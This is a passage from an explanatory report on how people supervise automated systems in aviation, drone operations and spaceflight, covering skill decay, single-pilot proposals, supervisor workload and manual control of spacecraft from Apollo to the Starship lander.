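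In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) pooled 18 experiments to see whether this happens generally. They ranked each system by its degree of automation, which rises as the machine does more of the work within a stage of the task or takes over later stages, such as deciding and acting instead of only gathering information. As Johnson (2025) summarises the results, more automation can improve routine performance and reduce workload, but people become less aware of the situation and recover less well from failures.

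Onnasch and colleagues found that these problems were most likely when automation went beyond analysing information to selecting actions. A display that shows which runways an aircraft could glide to leaves the pilot to compare them. If software always picks the runway, the pilot may be less prepared to choose one if the software fails.

Other researchers doubt that designers can use this trade-off to predict results in real workplaces. David Kaber pointed to inconsistent results among the experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning argue that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind as well as size, so designers can't use laboratory data to deduce how people will perform in them. In 2020 they reported that an experiment in a nuclear plant simulator did not show the expected trade-off. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, replied to Kaber that adjusting the model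 could answer some of these concerns. Wickens also worked on the meta-analysis, so his defence isn't independent.

The trade-off is plausible for a cockpit, because working pilots make many of the same monitoring errors as people in laboratories. But a designer can't use a pooled average from 18 experiments to predict how much worse a particular crew will recover. That requires trials with that crew's equipment and tasks.

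### Skills that last and skills that fade

Bainbridge expected both physical skill and knowledge to fade. A 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer measured each separately. They trained pilots to fly by instruments, stopped them from flying for four months and then tested them again. The pilots could still scan the instruments and move the controls well, but had become much worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising abnormal situations.

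Airline pilots keep flying, but they use some skills much less than others. Casner and colleagues tested whether the same division appears after years of working with automation. Their 16 pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours. In a simulator, they flew arrivals, approaches and missed approaches with different amounts of automation, while a second pilot handled routine tasks but gave no advice.

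The pilots still flew reasonably well by hand. During arrivals, they missed 8% of their assigned speeds by more than 10 knots with the autopilot on, and 15% or 23% when flying by hand, depending on which aids they had. With so few pilots, chance could explain the difference. Their speed control was worse during missed approaches, when events happen quickly.

Navigating without the flight management computer caused more trouble. The pilots had to use radio beacons and a paper chart, which all of them had learned to do early in their careers. Most could still operate the equipment, but many lost track of where they were or what came next. Four never set the course for the final approach, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the approach. Only one of the 16 pilots made none of the errors the researchers counted.

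The researchers also introduced three instrument faults and, without telling the pilots, disabled the warnings that would normally identify them:

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Identified the fault | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pilot's altimeter lagged | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% strayed from their altitude |
| The pilot's heading display was wrong | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% strayed from their heading |
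| Every airspeed display was wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% triggered the stall warning |

The pilots were good at noticing that something was wrong but worse at acting on it. In the first two cases, many never looked at a correct instrument elsewhere in the cockpit. In the third, 14 of the 16 pilots lowered the nose at the first stall warning, but only five added power. Half triggered the warning at least four times, and one triggered it 13 times.

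Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session also made more navigation errors and triggered more stall warnings. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who stop following the flight while the computer navigates gradually lose the ability to navigate without it. The results fit that explanation, but the researchers tested each pilot only once, so they couldn't show that these pilots had ever been better at the tasks or that inattention had caused any decline. A normal crew would also have had a second pilot who could point out the faults.

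The evidence therefore supports Bainbridge more strongly on knowledge than on physical skill, but all of these pilots had trained thoroughly in hand-flying before they relied on automation. Casner and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to future pilots who get less of that training, and Bainbridge had the same concern about the operators who would follow the first generation.

### Practising more than the controls

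Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand briefly in each shift, or having them practise on a simulator if that was impossible. Some operators may want to control the process by hand anyway. She knew of an automated plant where the night shift switched to manual unless managers were present.

Aviation authorities have adopted the same idea. In 2022 the FAA published an advisory circular, *Flightpath Management*, which recommends that airlines train pilots in manual flying and monitoring and give them opportunities to fly by hand on ordinary flights. The circular is guidance, so airlines may choose another approach. The FAA had already issued safety alerts encouraging manual flying. According to Aerospace America, Pritchett told this year's aviation conference that this was a change from engineers' assumption that autonomy should do everything.

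How pilots practise matters as much as how often. Of Casner's 16 pilots, 11 said they at least sometimes switched off the autopilot to keep their skills sharp but left the flight director on. Only two also flew with the flight director off, and none practised navigating by radio beacons without the computer's route. A pilot who steers towards the flight director's marker practises controlling the aircraft by hand, but the computer still works out where to go. An airline that only counted hours flown by hand could therefore record plenty of practice while its pilots' weakest skills continued to fade. A better approach would be for pilots to sometimes navigate without the computer while the other pilot uses it to check them. Since practice can also cause errors, it is safest in quiet airspace and good weather.

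Pilots can't safely practise most failures in flight, so they need a simulator. A simple one may be enough for practising navigation and diagnosis. Casner and colleagues cite good evidence that computer-based trainers can maintain these skills, which would make frequent practice cheaper. But Bainbridge thought only a realistic simulator could teach fast, accurate reactions.

Practising the same few failures may not help much. Seven of Casner's pilots said their airline's regular training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings, yet they handled the three faults no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures. Landman and colleagues (2018) had two groups of pilots practise handling problems in a simulator. The group that trained with varied and unpredictable problems later dealt better with a new, surprising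 one. The researchers tested the pilots soon after the training, so the experiment doesn't show how long the benefit lasts.

Bainbridge recommended teaching operators general strategies because nobody can simulate an unanticipated fault. She found it ironic that employers train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions don't cover a situation.

Training against automation bias has limited effects. In one experiment, students taught specifically about the bias missed fewer events. But the bias persisted after explicit training to verify what the automation does, even among people working in pairs. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the research, concludes that training and instructions can't prevent the bias, that experts show it as well as novices, and that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency. A safety assessment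 can credit such training with some improvement, but it shouldn't assume that trained crews check everything.

### Giving the monitor something to do

Requiring a supervisor to do something doesn't guarantee they will think about it. Plant managers used to make operators write down instrument readings at regular intervals, but Bainbridge observed that people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. A task is more likely to help if the person has to form their own expectation before seeing the machine's answer. For example, a pilot could estimate where the descent should begin and compare it with the computer's figure. Airlines already expect crews to make such checks, though Casner and colleagues question whether people can get much better at monitoring a system that seldom fails.

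Another option is *adaptive automation*, in which the machine takes over a task when the person is busy and gives it back later. Parasuraman and colleagues tested a simple version with 24 young adults on their desktop flight simulation. Eighteen did every task by hand for ten minutes, let the software do one task for ten, and then did everything by hand again. They repeated this cycle four times, while the other six worked without this automation.

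With one task automated, participants did better at steering and monitoring. The benefit shrank as they gained practice, and returning to manual control caused no lasting loss of performance. But participants had been away from a task for only ten minutes, which isn't long enough for much skill to fade. They also missed many of the small errors deliberately built into the automation, reporting only half of those in steering and a quarter of those in fuel management.

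Adaptive automation also creates more handovers, and people need to know which tasks the machine is doing at any moment. Otherwise, both pilots in a busy cockpit might assume the machine is monitoring the speed. A fixed schedule, such as a few minutes of manual navigation on every flight, is easier to follow but can't respond to a sudden rise in workload.

Supervisors can have too little to do as well as too much. Pilots in Casner's study let their thoughts wander most when the autopilot was flying, while participants in Parasuraman's missed faults when they had other tasks. In experiments Bainbridge reviewed, people controlled a single simple process better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a cockpit simulator, which was more complex. That suggests using automation most when the workload is high. People left to choose may do the opposite, as in one study she cites, where they let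 the computer do most of the work when they had little to do and overrode it when they were busy.

It also matters which tasks are automated. Pritchett suggests automating dull jobs, such as routine radio calls and broad system checks, and leaving the flying to pilots. Mitchell and colleagues, writing about people who oversee AI agents, recommend rotating supervisors to protect their attention and training them to recognise fatigue. On a flight, rotation requires a second qualified person, and the person taking over needs time to learn what the aircraft is doing. A workload limit should therefore cover how long a person has been watching, as well as how many tasks or vehicles they have.

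### Relying on someone who almost never has to act

Suppose a certain failure happens once in 100,000 flights, and a pilot makes 400 flights a year for 30 years. About 89% of such pilots will retire without experiencing it, and the rest will probably experience it only once. Ordinary work therefore can't prepare pilots for the failure, so any skill the design relies on has to come from training.

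Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely intervene. An airline that buys a more reliable system and then cuts simulator time to recover the cost may lose some of the added safety. The designer can prevent this by making simulator practice a condition of approval. For each failure left to the crew, the operating rules would state how often pilots must practice handling it. The designer would estimate *r*, the chance that the crew correct the failure in time, by testing pilots just before their next training session, when their skills are weakest.

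A less attentive supervisor can cancel out a small improvement in reliability, as in the earlier landing example. If the supervisor used to catch 80% of failures and the machine now fails half as often, more failures will get through than before once the detection rate drops below 60%. If the machine failed a tenth as often, fewer would get through even if the supervisor caught none. Designers who expect a modest gain should check how it affects supervisors' attention.

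Automation is easier to supervise when its failures are obvious. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. Automation should therefore show how much it is compensating, as in the earlier example of an autopilot coping with ice on the wings. People can't watch continuously for rare faults, so a separate alarm should detect them. The alarm also needs checking, preferably by an automatic test before each flight, because a crew can easily take a broken alarm's silence to mean that nothing is wrong.

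Bainbridge called for a reliable automatic response to failures that develop within seconds, whatever it costs. She argued that nobody should build the system if no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. For slower failures, well-rehearsed manual responses can give the supervisor time to think. This works only if the organisation keeps funding rehearsals through years when nobody needs the responses. If it won't, the safety assessment should not assume that the supervisor will catch those failures.

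## Flying with fewer pilots on board or with pilots on the ground

On an airliner, each pilot is the person most likely to notice that the other has stopped paying attention. Manufacturers have proposed leaving only one pilot in the cockpit for part of the flight, or replacing the second pilot with automation or someone on the ground. Whether either proposal is safe depends on what the second pilot does and who or what could do it instead.

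| Job | Could a machine do it? | Could a pilot on the ground do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Check the other pilot's actions and decisions | For predictable tasks, such as comparing a typed altitude with the cleared one | Yes, if the link works and they are following that flight closely |
| Share the work in busy moments | Partly, for example by calculating landing distances | Much of it, though coordinating from a distance takes extra effort |
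| Take over from a pilot who collapses | Only if it can detect the collapse and land the aircraft | Only with a reliable link and a way to block the collapsed pilot's inputs |
| Let the other pilot rest | Only if it can be left in charge | Only if the aircraft stays safe when the link fails |

Long flights now carry a third or fourth pilot so that the crew can sleep in turns. In *extended minimum-crew operations*, only two pilots would be on board, and each would fly alone for part of the cruise while the other slept. European guidance already lets one pilot nap for up to 45 minutes while the other flies, but the new rest periods could last 150 minutes. In *single-pilot operations*, one pilot would fly from take-off to landing with no other pilot in the cockpit.

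### One pilot awake in the cruise

The Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre led a study of both ideas for EASA. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) examines what would change in about 25 situations, from routine radio calls to engine failures, if one pilot were resting. The study drew on published research, interviews with manufacturers, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments.

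One hazard is that a lone pilot could become ill without anyone noticing. In an older experiment, pilots took 30 seconds to 4 minutes, and 90 seconds on average, to notice a colleague's simulated subtle incapacitation. Rutten and colleagues found no instrument that could detect incapacitation as well as a second pilot. Cameras can track drooping eyelids, but sunglasses or poor light may interfere. Software can look for illogical control inputs, but a pilot may make no inputs for long stretches of the cruise. Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but the pilot could be unconscious for almost that long between checks, and cargo flights may have no cabin crew.

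The lone pilot might also fall asleep. In an A320 simulator, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots believed they had briefly nodded off. Healthy pilots need a toilet break about every two hours on average, but a lone pilot can't leave the controls.

Waking the other pilot doesn't immediately restore a full crew, because *sleep inertia*, the grogginess after waking, can impair thinking for up to 35 minutes. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a person typically has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. A sleeping pilot would have to wake up, realise what was happening and put on a mask in that time.

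*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes how nine crews each handled two emergencies in an Airbus A350 simulator. In one, a passenger became ill, seemed to recover and then had a heart attack. In the other, the aircraft lost two hydraulic systems. The captain waited outside the simulator until the lone pilot called for help. The procedure then barred the captain from acting or joining in decisions for 15 minutes, to represent recovery from sleep.

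In 8 of the 18 runs, the lone pilot decided on a diversion without waiting for the captain, and in 4 of these the crew later changed the airport. One pilot had chosen Lisbon, overlooking that strong crosswinds had closed it. After returning, the captain also asked for directions to Lisbon, and the first pilot realised the mistake only when the two discussed the situation. A second pilot can therefore make the same mistake as the first, but discussing the decision gives them another chance to find it.

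Waiting for the captain could be risky too. One pilot with the double hydraulic failure kept flying towards Iceland during the recovery period, although the aircraft's display showed an instruction to land as soon as possible. In 11 of the 18 runs, the returning captain didn't fully follow the 15-minute rule. Several pilots called the rule artificial, and a captain would probably not sit silently through a real emergency.

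The lone pilot also had to judge when to call for help. In the medical emergency, four pilots called the captain after the first or second report from the cabin, and five waited until a doctor asked for an immediate diversion. Some said they would probably have waited longer on a real flight. A first officer with full authority to wake the captain may still hesitate when it could be a false alarm.

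Rutten and colleagues warn that nine crews are too few to estimate how likely any of these problems would be. The captains spent the solo period in a briefing room or a coffee bar, so the experiment didn't test real sleep inertia. The crews also never flew the same emergencies with both pilots present throughout, so we can't tell from the four changed decisions how many mistakes came from flying alone.

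The final report concludes that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated", which is a weaker claim than that solo periods are more dangerous. Manufacturers had told the researchers that new cockpits would detect incapacitation and support a lone pilot, but hadn't explained how, so the researchers couldn't assess these systems. According to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025), EASA based its conclusion on current cockpit designs and wants further research and new technology before it recommends any change. Those who want to remove a pilot bear the burden of proof, which is reasonable when the existing arrangement is very safe.

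### One pilot for the whole flight

*Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) identifies safety risks of single-pilot airliners from published research and earlier parts of the project, without a new simulator trial. It cites US accident records from the 1980s that include 32 cases of pilot incapacitation on charter and other on-demand flights. These led to 32 deaths, all on flights with one pilot. In the 51 cases on scheduled airline flights, the other pilot recovered the aircraft safely each time. Accident records may leave out lone pilots who felt ill but managed to land, so the true difference could be smaller.

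Milder impairment is much more common. Pilots in the project's survey reported noticing it in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. The survey didn't define "subtle incapacitation", and many answers probably describe tiredness, but a tired pilot also benefits from having someone beside them.

Rutten and colleagues consider four replacements for the second pilot:

- **Nothing new:** the airline flies today's aircraft with one pilot. They reject this because it would not be as safe.
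- **A trained person in the cabin:** a flight attendant, for example, could help in an emergency. The airline would need one on every flight and would have to keep their skills fresh.
- **Automation:** the pilot would manage the systems and make decisions.
- **A ground operator:** this person could assist one flight throughout, or supervise several and concentrate on one when it needs help. Assisting a single flight throughout saves no staff compared with two pilots on board.

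If automation replaces the second pilot, the aircraft must be able to continue safely after its only pilot collapses. Near the ground, it must detect the collapse almost instantly and complete or abandon the take-off or landing. Rutten and colleagues conclude that the aircraft would have to be able to fly autonomously. The pilot would then spend most of the time monitoring, which people do badly for long periods, and would be there mainly to decide what to do when something unforeseen happened.

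### NASA's comparison of crew sizes

Bailey and colleagues (2017) at NASA compared crew sizes with 36 airline pilots in a Boeing 737-800 simulator. Some pilots flew as a normal pair, some as a reduced crew with one pilot resting, and some alone. They faced six kinds of abnormal event, including a hydraulic leak.

Pilots flying alone had a significantly higher workload than pairs. They also rated safety and their own performance significantly lower. Yet pilots overcame the failures in all three arrangements.

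People on both sides can find support in these results. Werfelman (2018), writing for the Flight Safety Foundation, quotes the researchers' conclusion that human adaptability was instrumental in "completing safe recoveries, even in" single-pilot operations. ALPA says a 2017 study by NASA and the FAA found that single-pilot operations pose an unacceptable risk in an emergency. The results show that pilots had less spare capacity when alone, which matters if a second problem follows the first. But because all 36 pilots recovered, the results can't show how often lone pilots would crash, and the 737 cockpit was designed for two people.

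### The manufacturers' case and the unions' case

ATI's *Single Pilot Commercial Aircraft* (2019) traces the reduction in cockpit crews from four people on the de Havilland Comet of 1952 to three on a 1983 version of the Boeing 747 and two on the Airbus A350. The main motive for reducing crews further was originally money, and a possible shortage of pilots has since added to it. According to Harris's *Single-pilot airline operations* (2023), most major aircraft manufacturers and avionics suppliers are working on single-pilot aircraft.

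Supporters propose changing the cockpit as well as removing a pilot from it. Airbus's stated aims for periods when one pilot flies alone include managing drowsiness, simplifying the cockpit, helping with system failures and reducing the risk of error. Achieving these aims could make two-pilot flights safer too. Pilots might also get more sleep, though Rutten and colleagues couldn't tell whether they would be less tired overall.

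The savings are uncertain, since the EASA study expected no economic benefit unless regulators also allowed crews to work longer days. Pilots in the A350 experiment worried about that change. If a flight could legally reach its destination only when both pilots had taken their rest, waking one early could force a diversion, which would give the lone pilot another reason to delay waking the other.

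Pilots' unions argue that the second pilot is most valuable when something unexpected happens. ALPA's examples include the landing on the Hudson and a 2018 Southwest Airlines flight on which debris from a failed engine broke a cabin window. A second person can also try to stop a pilot who deliberately tries to crash, provided that person can get into the cockpit. FLYER reported that after the EASA study, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, considered the single-pilot idea stalled for now.

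Manufacturers have an interest in selling aircraft, and unions have an interest in protecting jobs. In the unions' examples, two pilots succeeded, but one pilot with better equipment might also have succeeded. The earlier crew reductions that manufacturers cite are a poor guide to the next step, because after airlines removed the radio operator and the flight engineer, they still had two people who could each land the aircraft. Removing one of those two takes away the last human backup.

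### Citation jets lose their exemptions

In 1984, the FAA began granting exemptions that let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation business jets certified for two. It expected the flights to provide data to help it decide whether to change the general rule. It announced the end of the exemptions in its *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026), published in late September.

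The exemptions belonged to companies that trained the pilots. In a review that began in 2024, the FAA found incomplete records, training in devices that the exemptions didn't allow, and improper checks of pilots, some with falsified records. Of 14 companies in one category, 13 lost their exemption or failed to get it extended. Once training ended, the companies had no role in the flights and no control over how pilots used the exemption, so a pilot might not learn that it had lapsed and could keep flying alone.

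The FAA also reviewed 18 years of accidents and found that Citations flown by one pilot under the exemptions had about twice the accident rate of other Citation models certified for one pilot. Both groups flew with one pilot, so the comparison doesn't show how much a second pilot would have helped. The FAA calculated the rates per aircraft rather than per hour flown, so a group that flew more hours would have a higher rate even if each hour was equally safe.

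One of the accidents it cites killed six people on board near San Diego in May 2025. The pilot had received an improper check six months earlier. In December, seven people died in North Carolina in a Citation that required two qualified pilots but had only one. Both investigations were still open when the FAA published its decision.

Two associations representing business aviation and Citation pilots asked for a delay of at least 90 days and for the accident data, according to AVweb's *Pilot Groups Seek 90-Day Pause on Citation Exemptions*. The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, later said he was open to considering alternatives with more training and modified aircraft, but AVweb's *Bedford Open to New Citation Single-Pilot Path* reports no change in policy. The strongest part of the FAA's case is its evidence of poor training and checking. Any plan for single-pilot airliners would also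 depend on oversight of training and checking.

### Automatic landing when the pilot can't fly

Some small aircraft already have a machine that can replace an incapacitated pilot for the rest of the flight. Garmin's emergency landing system, first certified in 2020, works as follows:

1. A passenger presses a button, or the system activates itself after signs that the pilot can't fly.
2. It chooses a runway, taking account of fuel, weather, terrain and runway length.
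3. It broadcasts its intentions by radio and shows the passengers what is happening.
4. It flies the approach, lands, brakes and shuts down the engine or engines.

A pilot who recovers can switch the system off.

According to the aircraft's operator, Buffalo River Aviation, both pilots in the December 2025 Colorado landing put on oxygen masks after the King Air lost cabin pressure and remained able to fly. They chose to leave the system engaged because they were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and didn't know what had caused the failure. They also had to accept all of the system's help or none of it. Meanwhile, the system automatically radioed that a pilot was incapacitated.

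This explanation comes from the operator, not from accident investigators. If it is right, the flight is good evidence that the system can land an aircraft in difficult conditions, but not that it can detect when pilots are incapacitated, since it treated two conscious pilots as if they couldn't fly. That mistake did little harm because landing was a sensible response anyway, although controllers received misleading information. A future version could let pilots keep the automatic landing while they choose the runway and talk to controllers themselves.

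### What changes when the pilot is on the ground

A ground pilot can't collapse from a loss of cabin pressure, and a colleague can take over at the end of a shift. But flying from the ground depends on a radio link, which adds delay. A command relayed through a satellite in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, takes roughly a quarter of a second to reach the aircraft. The pilot sees the result at least another quarter of a second later, and processing adds more time. An airliner landing at 137 knots travels about 70 metres each second.

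Delay makes hand-flying from the ground difficult because the pilot may correct an error, see no response and correct it again. By the time both corrections take effect, the aircraft has gone too far the other way. A remote pilot can more safely command a heading, an altitude or a landing site and let the onboard computer move the controls. The pilot can still direct the flight this way, but has little chance of saving it if the computer fails just before touchdown.

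Remote pilots also lack the sound, vibration and motion that pilots on board use to sense what the aircraft is doing. In April 2006, a US border patrol Predator B drone crashed near Nogales, Arizona. NTSB investigators found that one control console had locked up, so the pilot switched to the one beside it. A lever on that console that had been adjusting the camera now controlled the engine's fuel, and it was in a position that shut the engine off. A pilot on board would probably have felt the engine stop. The remote pilot saw only that the drone was losing height and didn't know why.

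The pilot then cut the radio link, expecting the drone to follow its lost-link plan, which was to climb and fly a set course until contact resumed. Without engine power, it couldn't climb. A lost-link plan therefore needs versions for both damaged and undamaged aircraft. Air traffic controllers must also know the plan so they can keep other aircraft out of the way.

When an onboard pilot and a ground pilot share control, the aircraft's safety depends on the communication link between them. The NASA paper *Cyber Safety and Security for Reduced Crew Operations (RCO)* therefore calls for highly reliable and secure communication. An attacker might also try to impersonate the ground pilot, as with a locked autopilot.

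### How many aircraft can one person supervise?

The savings from ground pilots come mainly from letting each one look after several aircraft. Olsen and Goodrich (2003) proposed a simple estimate of how many robots one person can handle, called *fan-out*:

fan-out = (time a vehicle can be left alone + time per intervention) / time per intervention

Suppose a delivery drone can fly for nine minutes before it needs a person's attention for one minute. The fan-out, or the number of drones one operator can handle, is (9 + 1)/1, which is ten. But with ten drones, the operator is busy every minute, and the estimate holds only if no two drones ever need attention at the same time.

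Real demands come at irregular times, so in the next table both times vary randomly, with the same averages of nine minutes and one minute. The figures come from a standard queueing calculation, which assumes that the operator loses no time switching between drones.

| Drones per operator | Share of the time when at least one drone is waiting | Average wait for attention |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 6 seconds |
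| 4 | 11% | 21 seconds |
| 6 | 27% | 43 seconds |
| 10 | 65% | 2 minutes |

Whether ten drones are too many for one pilot depends on what can happen to a drone while it waits for the pilot's attention. A two-minute wait may be harmless for a drone that has a full battery and can hover, but not for one drifting towards a power line.

These figures still assume that the drones' problems are unrelated. If a thunderstorm forces all ten to divert at once, the last one waits nine minutes. If each drone can safely wait only three minutes, one operator can handle at most four drones. The limit then depends almost entirely on the worst shared event rather than the average workload.

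People also need time to notice that a vehicle needs help and work out what it has been doing. When Cummings and Mitchell (2008) included these delays in a simulation, the number of drones one person could control fell by up to 67%. The operator's loss of awareness was the largest cause of the drop. A 67% drop would reduce the ten drones to about three.

Better automation may therefore increase capacity less than a designer expects. If a drone can fly alone for 99 minutes and needs one minute of help, its fan-out is 100. If the operator needs another four minutes to catch up after so long away, the fan-out drops to about 21. The same problem affects an airline's ground pilot who supervises several uneventful flights and then suddenly has to help a lone pilot with an engine fire.

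### Rules for drones and plans for air taxis

US rules for small drones avoid most of this problem. Under Part 107 of the federal aviation regulations, one person may fly only one drone at a time, and the pilot or an observer must be able to see it. The FAA can waive either requirement, and companies have used case-by-case approvals to test larger operations.

In August 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108, rules for routine drone flights beyond visual line of sight. The rules would shift responsibility from an individual pilot to the company. An operations supervisor would oversee the whole operation, and flight coordinators would monitor highly automated drones and intervene when necessary. A delivery company with the simpler of two kinds of approval could have up to 100 drones active at once. This limit applies to the company's fleet and doesn't establish how many drones one coordinator can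 safely monitor. The FAA can change any of these terms before it adopts a final rule.

Air taxi companies want to use similar supervision for passenger flights. Wisk, a US company, is developing a four-seat aircraft with no pilot on board and plans for each supervisor on the ground to oversee several flights. In 2023, China certified EHang's two-seat EH216-S to carry passengers without a pilot on board, under supervision from a ground control centre.

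Air taxi passengers might fall ill or notice smoke, so they would need a way to reach the supervisor, and the aircraft would need a safe response if the link failed while they were talking. If several aircraft share a landing site, its closure would also force the supervisor to divert them all at once. With three air taxis and two minutes to arrange each diversion, the third would wait four minutes before the supervisor could start on it, which could use a large part of its battery reserve. Before approving a ratio of aircraft to supervisors, a regulator could ask the company to close a landing site without warning in a full-scale simulation and show that every aircraft still lands with power to spare.

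## Human control of spacecraft

A crewed spacecraft, like an air taxi with a ground supervisor, has people in two places who might need to control it. Astronauts can act without a radio link, but they may be ill, busy or unable to see outside. Controllers on Earth can consult dozens of specialists, but their commands take longer to arrive the farther away the spacecraft is. Since the first human spaceflight, engineers have argued about how much control to leave to the software. In 2026, NASA and SpaceX are arguing about this over a lunar lander for astronauts.

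### What NASA requires

Before its astronauts fly on a spacecraft, NASA has to certify that the craft is safe enough for people, a process it calls *human-rating*. NASA (2023) sets three requirements for this that are easy to confuse:

- The crew must be able to control the spacecraft's flight path and attitude by hand. NASA makes an exception for the climb through the atmosphere if the rocket has so little margin for heat and stress that steering it by hand would bring no benefit.
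- The crew must be able to override high-level automation, such as an automatic abort or a change of mode, unless the switch to manual control would itself cause a catastrophe.
- The spacecraft must be able to perform every function that keeps the crew alive without communicating with Earth.

NASA calls a spacecraft *autonomous* if it works without help from Earth, and *automated* if a machine controls it. A capsule is therefore autonomous when astronauts fly it by hand with the radio off, and automated but not autonomous when a computer in Houston steers it.

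A spacecraft can meet one of these requirements and fail another. For example, astronauts who could cancel an automatic abort but couldn't choose where to fly next would have an override without manual control of the flight path.

Under NASA's definition, manual control can still pass through a computer. At a minimum, the crew must be able to bypass the *guidance*, which determines where the spacecraft should go, and give their own commands to the *flight control system*, which works the engines and thrusters. They must be able to fly any path that the flight control system can produce, so a choice of three landing sites selected by the guidance would not qualify. The most robust version gives the crew a separate flight control system that still works when the main one fails. The crew also need displays, cameras or windows that are good enough to fly by, and the spacecraft has to handle well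 when nothing is broken.

*Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards* (Bayt, 2024) sets nearly the same requirements for spacecraft that travel beyond low Earth orbit, other than NASA's Orion capsule. Bayt also explains that having several computers protects the crew if one breaks, but an unexpected condition can stop them all at once if they run the same program. A manual mode that runs on that program would fail too, and restarting the computers may take longer than the crew has. Bayt prefers a backup that differs from the main system, possibly with different software.

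NASA also requires that one inadvertent action by an astronaut or a controller not cause a catastrophe, even after another part of the system has failed. SpaceShipTwo, which broke apart after its copilot moved a lever too early, would not have met this requirement.

### How Apollo crews landed on the Moon

The Apollo landings show how much a computer can do during a "manual" landing. The lander came down in three stages:

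1. From about 50,000 feet, the computer slowed the lander, controlling both the engine and the direction in which the lander pointed.
2. At roughly 7,000 feet, the computer tilted the lander so that the commander could see the landing area. A number on the display told him where to look through a scale on his window to find the spot the computer was aiming for. He could move that spot by nudging a hand controller, and the computer then flew to the new one.
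3. In the last few hundred feet, the commander took over the steering. He tilted the lander with the hand controller, which directed some of the engine's thrust sideways and moved the lander across the ground. Each click of a switch changed the rate of descent by one foot per second. The computer adjusted the engine to hold that rate and worked out which thrusters to fire.

During the first crewed Moon landing, in July 1969, Neil Armstrong saw that the computer was taking him towards boulders beside a large crater. He took over the steering and flew on to smoother ground. The computer couldn't have avoided the boulders by itself because it had no sensor to detect them.

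During the same descent, the computer became overloaded and displayed alarms that the crew didn't recognise. It restarted itself and kept its most important tasks running. Specialists in Houston knew that the landing could go on, and the crew heard this about half a minute after the first alarm.

On all six Apollo landings, the commander flew the last few hundred feet manually, with help from a computer. This was the normal method for that part of the descent, although Lega Nerd's *La NASA e SpaceX litigano sui controlli manuali di Starship* (2026) describes manual control as the backup on every landing. The landings were manual by NASA's present definition because the commander bypassed the guidance and could fly where he liked. The lander also had a mode in which the commander controlled the throttle himself and another in which the computer flew all the way to the ground, but no crew landed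 with either.

The six successful landings show that this division of work was a good one, but they don't show that automatic landings would have failed. Five of the seven uncrewed Surveyor probes that NASA sent to the Moon between 1966 and 1968 landed automatically. The Surveyors couldn't see boulders either, but neither of the two failures resulted from landing on one.

### Failures of people and of automation

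Soviet engineers locked the manual controls of Yuri Gagarin's Vostok capsule before he became the first person in space in April 1961, because nobody knew whether weightlessness would disturb his mind. To unlock them, he had to open an envelope and enter a three-digit code. The designers reasoned that a man who could do that was fit to fly. Several colleagues reportedly told him the code before launch, but he never needed it because the automation worked. The lock was a crude test of the pilot's ability, and it would have delayed him in an emergency.

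Four years later, a Soviet crew did need manual control. In March 1965 the automatic system that should have pointed Voskhod 2 for its return to Earth failed. Pavel Belyayev and Alexei Leonov lined up the capsule by hand and fired the braking rocket one orbit late. Manual control probably saved their lives, but the cabin's design made it awkward to use. They had to leave their seats to look through the sight, then get back into them to restore the capsule's balance before firing. This reportedly delayed the firing by 46 seconds. A spacecraft in low orbit covers almost 8 kilometres each second, so the delay alone moved the landing point by about 360 kilometres. They landed in a snowy forest and spent two nights there before reaching safety.

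In June 1997 manual control led to the worst collision in the history of space stations. Vasily Tsibliyev was testing manual docking from aboard the Russian station Mir, using hand controllers to steer an uncrewed Progress supply ship towards it. He relied on a television picture from the ship's camera, in which Mir was hard to make out against the clouds below. Engineers had turned off the radar that normally measured distance and speed, because they suspected it had interfered with the picture in an earlier attempt. His crewmates tried to find the ship through the windows and measure its distance with a handheld device. By the time they saw it, it was too close to stop. It punctured one of Mir's modules, which the crew had to seal off to save their air.

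No pilot could have judged the approach reliably from that picture, although an investigator could call what happened pilot error. NASA now states that a crew can't fly safely by hand without adequate information. When an uncrewed spacecraft approaches a crewed one, NASA also requires that the crew be able to at least order it to hold its position, continue or back away.

Automation can also fail for lack of good information. In April 2005 NASA launched DART (not the later asteroid mission of the same name), an uncrewed spacecraft that was supposed to find a satellite and manoeuvre around it without help. Its navigation software miscalculated its position and speed, so it kept firing its thrusters to correct errors that weren't there and used up its fuel. It also bumped into the satellite. DART had a collision-avoidance function, but this used the same wrong data. Controllers were off the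 loop from launch and could only watch, because DART could not receive commands.

A person in radio contact with DART would have helped only if they had a better measurement of the distance to its target than DART did. Tsibliyev had full authority over the Progress but did not have such a measurement.

### The dispute over the Starship lander

SpaceX is building a version of its Starship spacecraft to take two astronauts at a time down to the Moon and back to Orion. Blue Origin is building a second lander, Blue Moon. NASA wants the first landing in 2028, on Artemis IV.

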